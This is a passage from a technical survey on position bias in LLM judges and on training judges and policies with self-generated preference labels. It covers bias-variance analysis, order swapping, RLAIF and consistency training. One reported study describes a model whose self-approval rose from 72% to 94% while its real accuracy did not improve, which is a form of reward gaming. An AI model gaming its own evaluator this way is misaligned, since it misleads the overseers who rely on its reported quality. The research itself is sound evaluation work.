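The first part is the squared bias and the second is the variance. A pair with p = 0.8 has a squared bias of 0.64 and a variance of 0.16. A pair with p = 0.2 has the same variance but a squared bias of only 0.04, because the judge usually ranks it correctly.

Averaging more scores brings each answer's score closer to its long-run mean. If the correct answer has the higher mean, p falls towards 0. If the incorrect answer does, p rises towards 1, so more scoring makes the judge more reliably wrong. In this made-up example, the judge has the means the right way round for four pairs and the wrong way round for one:

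| | Error after one round | Squared bias | Variance | Error after many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four pairs | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0 |
| The fifth pair | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 1 |
| Average | 0.48 | 0.256 | 0.224 | 0.20 |

The average squared bias falls from 0.256 to 0.20 and stays there, while the variance disappears. All the remaining error comes from the fifth pair.

The researchers' own selector, SCORPIO, shuffles the candidates, splits them into groups of four and has the model compare and rate the candidates in each group in one call. It repeats this with new random groups and averages each candidate's ratings. One round for 128 candidates takes 32 calls.

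Comparing a solution with others can reveal a mistake that the model misses when it scores the solution alone. On the contest problem with the popular wrong answer, the model scored one wrong solution alone 20 times and rated it 10 out of 10 in 19 of them. In random groups of four, it rated the same solution 1 or 2 in 17 of 20 readings. In one of those groups, the model recognized that the problem allowed numbers below 1 with the help of another solution. Larger groups aren't always better, since groups of eight increased the bias on programming problems.

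On maths and puzzles, SCORPIO's best accuracy was 2 to 7 points above the better of V1 and separate ratings. On code, the three methods peaked at about the same level. SCORPIO still finished 14.3 points below pass@128 on average.

After 20 rounds, bias made up 66% to 87% of the remaining ranking error. Between 10 and 20 rounds, the variance fell by 19% to 28%, while the squared bias changed by at most 8%. The researchers fitted the curve a + b/√M to the variance after M rounds and estimate that bias's share of the error would reach 91% to 99% with many more rounds. These figures are for two fairly small models on three test sets. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the same pattern when choosing among eight attempts at command-line tasks, where its accuracy levelled off about 9 points below pass@8.

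"Bias" here means consistent misranking from any cause, such as a mistaken belief or a preference for a certain style. It also includes ties, because the measure counts a tie as an error. If a judge gives both answers 10 every time, the pair counts as pure bias, although a random tie-break would rank them correctly half the time.

Buvanesh and colleagues say that self-preference and order sensitivity "plausibly manifest as bias", but they don't measure how much each contributes. A constant preference for one slot probably contributes little to SCORPIO's plateau, because the published algorithm randomizes each candidate's slot in every round. Over many rounds, every candidate gets about the same bonus, so the preference adds variance, which more rounds reduce. It would add bias in a method that always shows the candidates in the same order.

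Changing the judge can reduce the bias. When GPT-OSS-20B replaced Qwen3.5-4B as the judge of Qwen's own answers, ranking error on HMMT fell from 0.17 to 0.07, and the accuracy of the selected answer rose from 67.6% to 75.0%. On code, accuracy rose from 57.0% to 71.6%. GPT-OSS-20B is the stronger model, so these gains don't show that independence alone helps. Gemma-4-E4B had about the same bias as Qwen on code, but the two disagreed on 13.9% of pairs, so some of their mistakes were different.

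The two research groups report different results for random pairing. Singh and colleagues found that pairing similar candidates, as V1 does, scored 76.3% on a programming test, against 72.5% for random pairing, a difference of five problems out of 131. Buvanesh and colleagues found that random pairs gave similar or lower ranking error at higher budgets, with less variance but sometimes more bias. Both results can be true because accuracy depends only on the top answer, while ranking error covers every pair of a correct and an incorrect answer.

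Misrankings do more damage when the model builds on the answers it keeps. In one method, the model repeatedly combines its earlier answers into new ones. Raising the number of candidates from 8 to 128 lowered the method's accuracy on code by 6 points. On one problem, answers with forbidden tool calls grew from 5.8% of the pool to 40%. Keeping only the half of the pool that SCORPIO rated highest after each round nearly eliminated these answers.

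### Swapped pairs within a larger set

A judge that sees several candidates together can change its choice between two of them because of a third. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* with a multimodal model that compares pictures from a separate image generator rather than its own samples. In one example, the judge chose image A from a set of three. After the researchers added a fourth image, which lost to both A and B in pairwise comparisons, the judge chose B.

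The researchers added fifty different worse images to each set, one at a time. To account for chance, they compared the results with those from adding fifty nearly identical copies of one worse image. Across five judges, the share of sets in which the winner changed was 22 to 31 percentage points higher with the different images than with the copies. For one 32-billion-parameter judge, the difference was still 24.7 points after averaging over all rotations of the list. Rotation can cancel the advantage an image gets from its position, but this effect comes from which images are present.

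The researchers' alternative, Swap-Pair, shows the judge only two images at a time. It runs each pair in both orders and adds the two log-odds, which cancels any constant bonus the judge gives to one slot. The results can still be circular, so the method drops an image if some rival beats it and also beats every image it beats. It then counts wins among the remaining images. Adding an image that this rule would drop can't change the winner, provided the pair results stay the same.

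The table compares ways of choosing among eight images. A score of 0 means the method does no better than a random pick, and 100 means it always picks the best image according to HPSv2.1, a model trained to predict human preferences.

| Method | Calls | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Each image rated alone | 8 | 43.1 |
| All images in one list | 1 | 47.5 |
| All rotations of the list | 8 | 58.0 |
| Every pair, one order | 28 | 47.7 |
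| Every pair, both orders, votes | 56 | 56.1 |
| Swap-Pair | 56 | 64.2 |

Showing each pair in a second order added 8.4 points when Chang and colleagues counted votes. Some of this gain may come from the one-order version always showing the lower-numbered image first, which gave image 1 the first slot in all seven of its comparisons and image 8 in none. Random orders would have spread the advantage of the first slot more evenly without extra calls. Swap-Pair added another 8.1 points with the same number of calls, by using log-odds where the vote count recorded a tie and by applying its elimination rule. Without log-odds, 56 calls on pairs did slightly worse than eight calls on rotated lists.

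Text judges may react differently to added candidates. SCORPIO's groups of four could have the same problem, but each candidate is grouped with different ones in every round, so no single other candidate affects all its ratings.

### When a second order is worth its cost

The additive model gives a rough estimate of how much extra calls help. Suppose five judges vote on X and Y, X is better by s = 1 in log-odds, and the first slot has a bonus of b = 1. The judges decide independently, never abstain when called only once, and break a tied vote at random.

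| How the judges vote | Calls | X wins |
|---|---|---|
| One call each, all in the same random order | 5 | 74% |
| One call each, a separate random order for each judge | 5 | 82% |
| Both orders, disagreements settled at random | 10 | 82% |
| Two calls each, every order random, all votes counted | 10 | 89% |
| Both orders, disagreements count for neither side | 10 | 91% |

Giving each judge its own random order adds 8 points and requires no extra calls. Doubling the calls adds another 7 to 9 points, mostly because there are more votes. Running exactly one call in each order adds only 2 points over random orders. A larger slot bonus would increase this 2-point advantage, and mistakes that the judges share would reduce the benefit of every extra vote.

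*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that generates up to 29 answers to a visual puzzle, 21 of them from GPT-5.2. Three runs of GPT-5.2 then act as judges, each reading all the answers and picking the top two. The system solved 72.9% of a held-out test set, the highest verified score when the results came out in February 2026. All three judges read the answers in the same order, which Land lists as a limitation. Shuffling the answers separately for each judge would need no extra model calls.

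Whether a system needs more samples or better judging depends on why it fails. With 16 answers per problem from GPT-5.2, the aspect-wise tournament failed to pick an available right answer on only 1.1% of HMMT problems, but 57% of the problems had no right answer in the pool. Judging each pair in a second order can't help with those. On Humanity's Last Exam, the tournament failed to pick an available right answer on about 13% of problems, so better judging could help more there. A developer can use problems with known answers to measure how often the pool lacks a right answer and how often the judge fails to pick one that is there.

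Judging also gets harder with more samples. When Buvanesh and colleagues ran V1 on programming problems, raising the number of answers from 8 to 128 widened the gap between V1's accuracy and pass@N from about 5 points to 11.

With many candidates, randomly regrouping them is usually a better use of calls than judging each pair in both orders. Comparing every pair of 128 answers in both orders would take 16,256 calls, while 20 rounds of SCORPIO take 640 and vary both each answer's position and the answers it is compared with. Repeating a comparison in the opposite order makes more sense when that comparison decides the outcome, as in a knockout match or a choice between two finalists. It is most useful when the developer can read the judge's token probabilities.

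## Training a model on its own preference labels

Training on the judge's verdicts changes the model's weights, so a mistaken verdict can affect every answer the model writes afterwards, whereas a mistake in selection affects only the answer that the user sees.

### RLAIF with both orders

Lee and colleagues' version of RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) is the standard early use of swapping in training. A judge model compares two candidate answers in both orders, writing a short explanation before each choice. The software takes each answer's probability from the tokens "1" and "2" and averages it over the two orders to produce a soft preference label.

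A reward model, like the preference model in Constitutional AI, learns from these labels to score one answer at a time. Let y be the label, meaning the probability that X is the better answer, and let d be the score of X minus the score of Y. Training reduces this loss:

loss = −y × log σ(d) − (1 − y) × log σ(−d)

The loss is smallest when σ(d) = y, so the ice pair's averaged label of 0.585 would train the reward model towards a gap of 0.34. The label of 0.77 from the first order alone would train it towards 1.21. In the last stage, reinforcement learning trains the policy (the model that writes the answers) to get higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

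When the training labels came from the largest PaLM 2 model, human raters preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time. When the labels came from humans, the figure was 73%. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. Both methods made the summaries longer, and adjusting for length lowered the summary figures to 59% and 61%.

Three sizes of PaLM 2 judged the same kind of summary pairs:

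| Judge | Same slot in both orders | Slot favoured in those cases | Agreement with human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L (largest) | 18% | First, 94% of the time | 78.0% |
| PaLM 2 S | 21% | Second, 91% | 73.8% |
| PaLM 2 XS (smallest) | 56% | Second, 99% | 62.7% |

The agreement figures are for averaged labels, so they don't show how accurate labels from a single order would have been. They also don't separate the effect of position bias from that of general ability, since the smallest model probably has more position bias and less general ability.

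The reward model scores each answer separately, so it cannot prefer a slot itself, and this limits the harm from the judge's slot preference. As in Constitutional AI, that preference acts mostly as noise in the labels, which partly cancels out over thousands of pairs. A reward model trained on PaLM 2 XS's labels agreed with human preferences 66.4% of the time, slightly more often than the labels themselves did, though Lee and colleagues measured the two figures on different pairs.

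### A judge no larger than the policy

These experiments trained PaLM 2 XS, so the largest judge was scoring a smaller model's output. Lee and colleagues repeated the summary experiment with PaLM 2 XS as the judge. Raters preferred the trained model to the starting model 68% of the time, which was not statistically different from the 71% with the largest judge. After adjusting for length, both figures were 59%. PaLM 2 XS picked the same slot in both orders on more than half of pairs, but its labels still gave a useful training signal once averaged across the two orders.

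This was close to self-scoring, but the policy had been trained further on summaries and the judge had not. In the helpful-dialogue experiment, the judge and the starting policy were the same checkpoint, and raters preferred the trained policy 66% of the time. That experiment used direct RLAIF, which has no separate reward model. The judge rates each new answer from 1 to 10, and that rating is the reward, so there is no candidate order to swap.

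Reward models learn from the starting policy's answers, so their scores may become less accurate as the policy changes. Direct RLAIF also avoids this problem. For summaries, raters preferred direct RLAIF to the version with a reward model in 60% of comparisons, or 56% after adjusting for length. This result doesn't isolate the effect of swapping, because direct RLAIF used ratings while the other version used swapped pairs.

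Lee and colleagues did not train a policy on labels made by showing the judge each pair of summaries in only one order. Their closest experiment compared two judge prompts, both with swapping. The better prompt raised agreement with people from 76.1% to 78.0%, and raters preferred the resulting policy's summaries 59% of the time. Small improvements in the labels may therefore matter. However, the reward model from the better prompt was less accurate on held-out human preferences, at 74.2% against 77.9%, so a correction that improves one of these measures may not improve the others.

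Lee and colleagues estimated that labelling a pair in both orders would cost $0.06 at GPT-4's prices at the time, compared with $0.67 for a human label. Averaging over 16 explanations sampled at a temperature of 1 made the labels worse, lowering agreement from 78.0% to 72.8%.

### Averaging, discarding or randomising

Developers commonly handle a pair whose winner changes with the order in one of three ways. Lee and colleagues average the results from the two orders. In *DMoERM*, Quan (2024) discards the pair. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes showing each pair only once, in a random order, which takes less compute but doesn't show whether the verdict would have changed.

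Take 100 pairs and a judge that flips on 56 of them, as PaLM 2 XS would. Suppose that it names the better answer in 35 of the other 44. With hard verdicts, the expected labels are:

| Treatment | Calls | Right winner | Wrong winner | Label of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average both orders | 200 | 35 | 9 | 56 |
| Discard flipped pairs | 200 | 35 | 9 | 0 |
| One random order | 100 | 63 | 37 | 0 |

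If the order is random, each flipped pair has a 50% chance of being labeled correctly, so on average 28 of the 56 are correct. Adding the assumed 35 gives 63, which is close to PaLM 2 XS's measured agreement of 62.7%, so the assumption is plausible.

Averaging and discarding differ because a label of 0.5 trains the reward model to bring the two scores closer together, while a discarded pair has no effect. If all 100 pairs had the same true gap, averaging would train the reward model towards a win probability of 0.63, or a gap of 0.53. Discarding would train it towards 35/44 (about 0.80), or a gap of 1.36. The ranking is the same, but discarding makes the gap in rewards more than twice as large, which weakens the penalty for drifting relative to the reward.

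Using a random order gives the same expected label y as averaging the labels from both orders. The slope of the loss with respect to d is σ(d) − y, which is linear in y, so the expected training update is also the same. Randomising only makes the individual updates noisier.

A developer with a fixed budget can therefore compare 100 pairs in both orders or 200 different pairs in one order each. One way to choose is to treat each label's distance from 0.5 as the signal and divide the total signal by its standard deviation. With the judge above, this ratio is 4.3 for 100 pairs in both orders and 3.8 for 200 pairs in one order. With a judge like PaLM 2 L, which flips on 18% of pairs and is right 78% of the time, the ratios are 7.9 for both orders and 9.6 for one. In this simple calculation, judging a pair in the second order is a better use of a call than judging a new pair only when the judge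 flips on roughly half of pairs or more. Soft labels would favour the second order somewhat more, because they record which verdict was stronger, and so would the cost of generating answers for the extra pairs.

Randomizing the order of the answers protects against a systematic error, but it doesn't make a very biased judge accurate. The February 2026 paper on rubric-based reward models tested a judge called RRM-7B on a set of instruction-following comparisons. Its accuracy was 75.8% with the answers in one order and 29.6% in the other, so a developer who tested only the better order would have thought it capable. With the order randomized, its labels would be right about 52.7% of the time, barely better than guessing.

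### The pairs that discarding removes

Discarding also changes which comparisons the model learns from. Close pairs flip most easily, so they are the likeliest to disappear. Suppose that half of the 100 pairs are easy and half are close:

| Pairs | Number | Flipped | Kept | Kept with the right winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 16 | 34 | 30 |
| Close | 50 | 40 | 10 | 5 |
| All | 100 | 56 | 44 | 35 |

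Most of the pairs the filter removes are close ones, so easy pairs grow from 50% of the data to 77%. The kept labels are about 80% accurate overall, but the judge's labels on close pairs are still no better than chance.

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) measured this with 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had rated for quality. They call a pair resolved if the judge prefers the same argument in both orders. The table compares pairs whose human ratings were nearly equal with pairs where people had the strongest preference. The two judges are Gemma-4 models that the researchers call 4B and 31B.

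| Judge | Flips, nearly equal | Flips, strongest preference | Resolved accuracy, nearly equal | Resolved accuracy, strongest preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 35.1% | 22.7% | 55.0% | 93.3% |
| 31B | 16.6% | 2.6% | 57.1% | 95.0% |

Both judges flipped more often on close pairs, as expected. The filter favored clear pairs less than in the made-up example, since a clear pair was only about 1.2 times as likely as a close one to survive. The judges' accuracy is more of a concern. When the 4B judge gave the same verdict in both orders on a close pair, it agreed with people only 55% of the time. Human ratings that differ so little are unreliable, so some of those disagreements may not be errors. Still, getting the same verdict in both orders on a close pair is weak evidence that the verdict is right, and pairs drawn from a model's own samples are often close.

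Quan presents losing close pairs as a benefit because small differences may add noise to the training data. The method used a commercial model to compare answers on single qualities, such as empathy in role-play, and kept only the labels that remained consistent after a swap. Reward models trained on six such qualities reached 80% to 86% accuracy on test labels of the same kind. If the test labels went through the same filter, those figures exclude the hardest comparisons.

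Filtering can help training when it removes labels that are likely to be wrong. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes experiments with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Two models improved on almost all benchmarks when the training data excluded pairs where an independent reward model scored the rejected answer higher. Because this filter uses a second model, it can catch a wrong verdict that the judge gives in both orders, which swapping can't.

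Discarding suits standard DPO, which expects one preferred and one rejected answer per pair, and averaging suits a reward model trained on probabilities. Averaged soft labels are probably safer for a policy that must learn to tell good answers from slightly better ones, because they keep the close pairs without forcing either answer to be marked as preferred.

### Training with one order or two

The closest test of swapping in training used an image generator and a separate judge model, so it isn't self-scoring. Chang and colleagues used their Swap-Pair comparisons as the reward in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has a model produce several outputs for one prompt and learn from how each compares with the group. The generator made eight images for every prompt. The judge compared all 28 pairs in both orders, and each image's reward was its number of wins, with half a point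 for a tie.

The researchers kept the judge fixed and changed only how they asked it. The reward from both orders trained a better generator than the reward from one order, according to the preference model HPSv2.1. Its win rate against the untrained generator was also 10.2 points higher than with a reward from rating each image alone, and 11.4 points higher than with a reward from showing all eight at once. The reward from both orders did slightly better than the one published with Pref-GRPO, an earlier one-order method, when both used Pref-GRPO's judge, but the difference may be due to chance.

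Measurements on the images before training suggest why the second order helped. Within a group, the ranking from one order had a correlation of 0.41 with HPSv2.1. Counting votes from both orders raised it to 0.48, and adding the log-odds raised it to 0.51. Shuffling the images changed the top choice in 48.4% of groups with one order, 15.6% with votes from both orders, and none with the added log-odds.

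These results support swapping, but they don't show how much of the benefit requires a second call. As in the selection test, the one-order version used a fixed order instead of a random one, which may explain some of the difference. The two-order version also used twice as many judge calls. With that many calls, the one-order version could have covered more prompts.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used both orders in true self-scoring, with the 4B model as both writer and judge. For each prompt, the model wrote eight arguments about a moral dilemma from a classic novel, then judged all 28 pairs in both orders, making 56 judgments. Every training step updated the weights it used for both writing and judging. If the two orders gave different winners, the software recorded a tie.

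To turn wins and ties into rewards, the researchers used the Rao–Kupper model, a version of Bradley–Terry that allows ties:

P(i beats j) = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_i) + ν × e^(s_j))

Here s_i is the strength of argument i, and ν, which is greater than 1, controls how common ties are. When ν = 2, two equally strong arguments each win a third of the time and tie a third of the time. An argument's reward is its fitted strength minus a penalty for length. Its training signal is that reward minus the average reward of the other seven arguments.

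Training changed the model's judging as well as its writing. On the human-rated arguments, the share of pairs the model left unresolved rose from 33.5% to 47.3%. Most of these were flips, which grew from about 30% to 38.5% of all pairs. On pairs the model resolved both before and after training, its agreement with people hardly changed. Recording flips as ties kept the extra order effects out of the rewards but left fewer comparisons with a winner to learn from. The researchers swapped the order in every run, so the experiment doesn't show what training without swapping would have done.

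### Training the judge itself

A developer can also train the judge on its own verdicts. The order of the answers within each training pair matters more for the judge than for a reward model, because the judge receives both answers together. If the better answer always came first, the judge could learn to output "A" regardless of the answers' content.

Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), a different group from the developers of PINE, avoided this in two ways in *Self-Taught Evaluators*. For each user request, a model wrote a normal answer and a good answer to a slightly different request. The second answer should be worse for the original request, so the researchers had a likely winner without asking people. They put the winner in a random slot. The judge, which started as Llama-3-70B-Instruct, produced 15 explanations and verdicts for each pair. The researchers kept one that named the intended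 winner, or dropped the pair if none did. They also balanced the number of A and B verdicts in the training data.

After five rounds, the judge's accuracy on RewardBench, a test of preference judgments, had risen from 75.4% to 88.3%. But accuracy was 85.5% when the better answer always came first and 91.1% when it always came last. Only pairs whose verdict changed with the order can cause that difference, so the verdict changed on at least 5.6% of pairs. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting the average of the two orders, 88.3%. Five random orders gave between 88.3% and 88.9%, so a single random order measured overall accuracy nearly as well, though it hid the judge's preference for the last answer.

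On another test, HelpSteer2, they also reported the share of pairs that the judge got right in both orders. If the judge must choose a winner, a flipped pair is right once and wrong once, so the flip rate follows from two published numbers:

flip rate = 2 × (average accuracy − accuracy in both orders)

The flip rate is 2 × (65.5 − 56.5) = 18.0% before training and 2 × (71.0 − 60.6) = 20.8% after five rounds. The judge became more accurate but not more consistent. Random slots and balanced verdicts can stop training from teaching a slot preference without removing the order effects a judge already has. Some of these flips are probably due to chance, since the judge sampled its verdicts at a temperature of 0.7.

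Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, built training labels from the judge's agreement with its own other verdicts. In each round, the judge gives eight verdicts on a pair, scored −1 for the first answer and +1 for the second. The software adds the average of these verdicts to the average of the labels from earlier rounds. The sign of the sum becomes the new label:

label = sign(average of current verdicts + average of past labels)

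If the current average is −0.2 and the past average is 0.5, the sum is 0.3 and the label favours the second answer. If the sum is zero, the reward is zero. Otherwise, a verdict earns 1 for matching the label and −1 for contradicting it. Matching verdicts can earn another 0.1 if their explanations resemble the others.

All eight verdicts are made with the options in the same order. A judge that always picked the first option would therefore agree with itself perfectly, and this procedure would reward it.

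Even so, the trained judge became less sensitive to order. For Qwen3-4B, accuracy in both orders, averaged over two benchmarks, rose by 5.3 points, compared with 1.4 points for ordinary reinforcement learning on human labels. If the standard accuracy on RewardBench is treated as an average over orders, the estimated flip rate is about 18% before training, 17% after ordinary training and 12% after ConsistRM. The experiment doesn't show why. Many of the flips may have been on nearly balanced decisions, which steadier judging would settle.

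Liang and colleagues report that label accuracy rose from 80.25% to 91.5% during training. They describe the method as needing no human labels, but they used human labels to choose the training pairs, removing those the model already judged correctly all eight times. Initial label accuracy could be quite different on a new, unfiltered task. If most of the initial labels were wrong in the same direction, the memory of past labels would help preserve the mistake.

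### Errors that both orders share

Some self-training methods avoid order effects by having the judge mark each answer as correct or incorrect. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025), a fixed copy of Qwen 2.5 7B judged the solutions that another copy was learning to write. The trained copy's score on a set of university integration problems rose by 8 percentage points to 43%. On arithmetic puzzles, the outcome depended on the judge's prompt. With the most explicit of four templates, training worked about as well as it did when a program checked the answers. With the other three, the judge's rewards eventually stopped tracking correctness.

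A judge's approval can rise without any rise in accuracy. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on its own verdicts about school maths problems. The model wrote four answers to each question and marked each one correct or incorrect. DPO then trained it to prefer an answer it had marked correct over one it had marked incorrect. Answers were also checked against the known solutions, but those results were not used in training.

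| | Judge's pass rate | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.716 | 0.209 |
| After training | 0.938 | 0.202 |

The results are averages over three training runs, each evaluated on the full test set of 1,319 problems. When Zhou replaced the judge's verdicts with the known answers and left the rest of the training unchanged, the judge's pass rate stayed about the same and accuracy rose by 0.03. The rising pass rate therefore came from training on the judge's verdicts, not from DPO itself.

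Zhou deliberately kept the model's accuracy low by limiting its written reasoning, which left plenty of wrong answers for the judge to approve. The difference between the pass rate and true accuracy can't exceed 1 minus the accuracy. When the model could reason at length, it started with an accuracy of 0.836, and the difference after training was only 0.086. In a repeat with a Gemma model, the judge's approval rose significantly in three of five runs.

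This judge scored single answers, so the experiment doesn't test candidate swaps. But swapping would not reveal the same kind of error in a pairwise judge. Suppose a pairwise judge prefers a wrong answer by 2 in log-odds and the first slot adds a bonus of 1. The judge favors the wrong answer in either order, choosing it with probability σ(3) = 0.95 when it comes first and σ(1) = 0.73 when it comes second. If training increases the mistaken preference to 4, the probabilities become 0.99 and 0.95.

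The chance that the model picks the wrong answer in both orders rises from 70% to 95%. The flip rate on such pairs falls, and a filter that keeps only consistent verdicts lets more of the errors into the training data. Averaging the log-odds still favors the wrong answer by 4.

In the moral arguments case, consistency improved after training but accuracy fell. Reversing the options in ambiguous dilemmas changed the 4B model's own decision 6.6% of the time, down from 14.3% before training. Its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it accepted the user's framing of a situation in 7.5% of cases, up from 5.2%. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues conclude that training can make a model more consistent when options are reordered without improving its judgment.

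Zhou found that the judge accepted far fewer wrong answers when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate. It accepted 1.2% of wrong answers this way, but when it was only asked to recompute the answer, it still accepted 71.9% after training. In a separate test on code, writing an answer first helped larger judges but made the smallest one worse, because its own solutions were mostly wrong. The strongest version, in which the judge solves the problem without seeing the candidate, needs a final answer that software can match, so it doesn't extend directly to summaries or advice.

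## Training a judge to give the same verdict in both orders

Averaging over the two orders at inference does not change the judge, so every new pair needs a second call. Training can instead make the judge less sensitive to order. The methods below all need either questions with known right answers or pairs in which the better answer is known.

### Adding copies and linking them

The simplest approach is to put every training pair into the data twice, once in each order, and change the correct letter to match. A version with half as many examples uses each pair once, in a random order. Neither version compares the judge's verdicts on a pair's two orders during training.

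A reward can link the copies by depending on both verdicts. Each cell of this table lists the reward for the verdict in the first order, then the reward for the verdict in the swapped order. J1 and PA-GRPO are methods described below.

| First order | Swapped order | Each verdict scored alone | Both must be right (J1) | Correctness plus agreement (PA-GRPO) | Agreement only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
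| Right | Right | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Right | Wrong | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, −2 | −1, −1 |
| Wrong | Right | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | −2, 0 | −1, −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the swapped verdict is right, every column gives a higher reward for a right verdict in the first order than for a wrong one. The columns differ when the swapped verdict is wrong. Scoring each verdict alone still rewards a right verdict in the first order. J1 and PA-GRPO give 0 whether the first verdict is right or wrong, so the judge gains no reward by correcting one order while the other stays wrong. Rewarding only agreement encourages the judge to repeat its mistake in the first order.

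### Rewarding only a pair of right verdicts

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama judges with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on 22,000 synthetic pairs of answers. For maths problems, the worse answer was a solution with the wrong result. For ordinary user requests, it was a reply to an altered version of the request, as in *Self-Taught Evaluators*. The judge wrote out its reasoning before each verdict and learned through GRPO.

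The researchers trained the 8B judge in three ways and tested it on PPE Correctness, a set of 12,700 answer pairs with checkable results. Training on each pair in one random order gave a flip rate of 36.7%. Adding the second order barely changed it (36.8%), but rewarding the judge only when it was right in both orders lowered it to 28.7%. On JudgeBench, a harder set of 350 pairs, adding the second order lowered the flip rate from 32.9% to 27.7%, and the stricter reward lowered it further to 26.0%. The paper's main benchmark results come from the judge trained on both orders without the stricter reward.

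Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a pointwise judge on the same pairs. It rated each answer separately from 0 to 10, and training rewarded it when the better answer got the higher rating. The order of the answers can't affect such a judge's verdict, but it gave equal ratings to 9.4% of the PPE pairs. It ranked 53.8% of pairs correctly, while the pairwise judge with the stricter reward was right in both orders on 43.9%. This comparison favors the pointwise judge, because pairs that the pairwise judge got right in only one order count as wrong. If a tie counts as half right, the pointwise judge's accuracy was 58.5%, almost the same as the pairwise judge's average of 58.3% over the two orders. Removing order effects therefore made little difference to accuracy on this test.

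### Pooling the two orders into one group

Ordinary GRPO compares outputs only with others for the same prompt, so it can fail to correct a severe slot bias. Suppose a judge always picks the first slot, and the software samples 16 verdicts in each order. All 16 are right in one order and wrong in the other. Every reward equals the average for its order, which leaves no difference for GRPO to train on.

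Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *J4R*, a third group led by a Xu, solve this by comparing all 32 verdicts with one another as well. The training signal for a verdict with reward R is:

(R − mean of all 32) / (standard deviation of all 32) + (R − mean of its own 16) / (standard deviation of its own 16)

In the example, the pooled mean and pooled standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right verdicts get a signal of +1 and the wrong ones get −1. The second term contributes nothing. If all 32 verdicts are wrong, neither term provides a signal.

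The researchers trained an existing 7-billion-parameter judge on about 10,000 pairs of right and wrong answers to maths and logic questions. ReasoningJudgeBench is their own test of 1,483 pairs. The table shows percentages, and training time is relative to the pooled method.

| Training | Time | JudgeBench: right in both | JudgeBench: same winner | ReasoningJudgeBench: right in both | ReasoningJudgeBench: same winner |
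|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.1 | 68.9 | 37.7 | 68.6 |
| One order per pair, balanced letters | 1 | 52.0 | 73.4 | 41.3 | 75.5 |
| Both orders as separate examples | 2 | 51.7 | 77.7 | 42.0 | 78.0 |
| Pooled term only | 1 | 49.1 | 69.4 | 38.0 | 68.6 |
| Pooled and separate terms | 1 | 56.9 | 81.1 | 45.0 | 80.5 |

The full method did best on every measure, and it took half as long as training on both orders as separate examples. The pooled term alone barely helped, so linking the orders isn't enough. The result also depended on the number of verdicts sampled per pair. With 24 instead of 32, the full method was right in both orders on only 40.7% of ReasoningJudgeBench pairs, slightly below the 41.3% for the balanced data.

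### Adding a reward for agreement

Permutation-Aware GRPO (PA-GRPO) also pools the orders, and it adds an explicit reward for agreement. In *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used it to train a judge on human votes from Chatbot Arena. The reward for each verdict is 1 if it is right or −1 if it is wrong, plus λ if it matches its counterpart in the other order or −λ if it contradicts it. The reward table above uses the default, λ = 1.

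When the counterpart is wrong, a right verdict earns 1 − λ and a wrong one earns λ − 1, so the wrong verdict earns more whenever λ is above 1. Consistent with this, raising λ from 1 to 2 for Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy on all four judging benchmarks, though only by 0.3 to 1.2 points.

Most of the gain in consistency came from rewarding correct verdicts. On MT-Bench, the untrained Llama judge picked the same winner in both orders on 25.2% of pairs. Ordinary GRPO raised this to 80.6%, and PA-GRPO raised it to 88.0%. Adding only the agreement reward to ordinary GRPO improved consistency on all four benchmarks, by 0.4 to 2.5 points, but accuracy fell slightly on three of them.

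The judge was trained on candidate swaps, which always change a response's slot and letter together. On PreferenceBench, it was consistent on 87.2% of pairs after a candidate swap, but on only 62.8% when the researchers changed just the letters and 66.9% when they changed just the order. A judge trained on one kind of swap may therefore remain sensitive to the others, so a developer who changes the template's identifiers should measure the flip rate again.

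### Where the newly consistent verdicts go

The J4R paper scores judges by the share of pairs they get right in both orders, and the J1 paper uses the same measure for some of its results. That share can rise without any improvement in judgment. Suppose a judge changes its verdict when the order is swapped on 30 of 100 pairs, and training makes it choose a random winner for each of those pairs and keep that winner in both orders. About 15 more pairs will then be right in both orders, and about 15 more will be wrong in both.

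The published figures are detailed enough to check for this. The share of pairs that a judge gets wrong in both orders is:

wrong in both = 1 − (accuracy in one order + accuracy in the other − right in both)

For J4R and PA-GRPO, the share of pairs judged wrongly in both orders is the share given the same winner in both orders minus the share judged correctly in both. The table compares each method with a simpler way of training the same model: both orders as separate examples for J1, balanced letters for J4R, and ordinary GRPO for PA-GRPO.

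| Method and test | Right in both | Wrong in both | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| J1's stricter reward, PPE Correctness | 39.1 → 43.9 | 21.5 → 27.3 | 58.8 → 58.3 |
| J1's stricter reward, JudgeBench | 42.0 → 45.4 | 27.5 → 28.5 | 57.3 → 58.5 |
| J4R, JudgeBench | 52.0 → 56.9 | 21.4 → 24.3 | 65.3 → 66.3 |
| J4R, ReasoningJudgeBench | 41.3 → 45.0 | 34.2 → 35.5 | 53.6 → 54.8 |
| PA-GRPO on Llama, MT-Bench | 65.4 → 71.7 | 15.2 → 16.3 | 75.7 → 77.6 |
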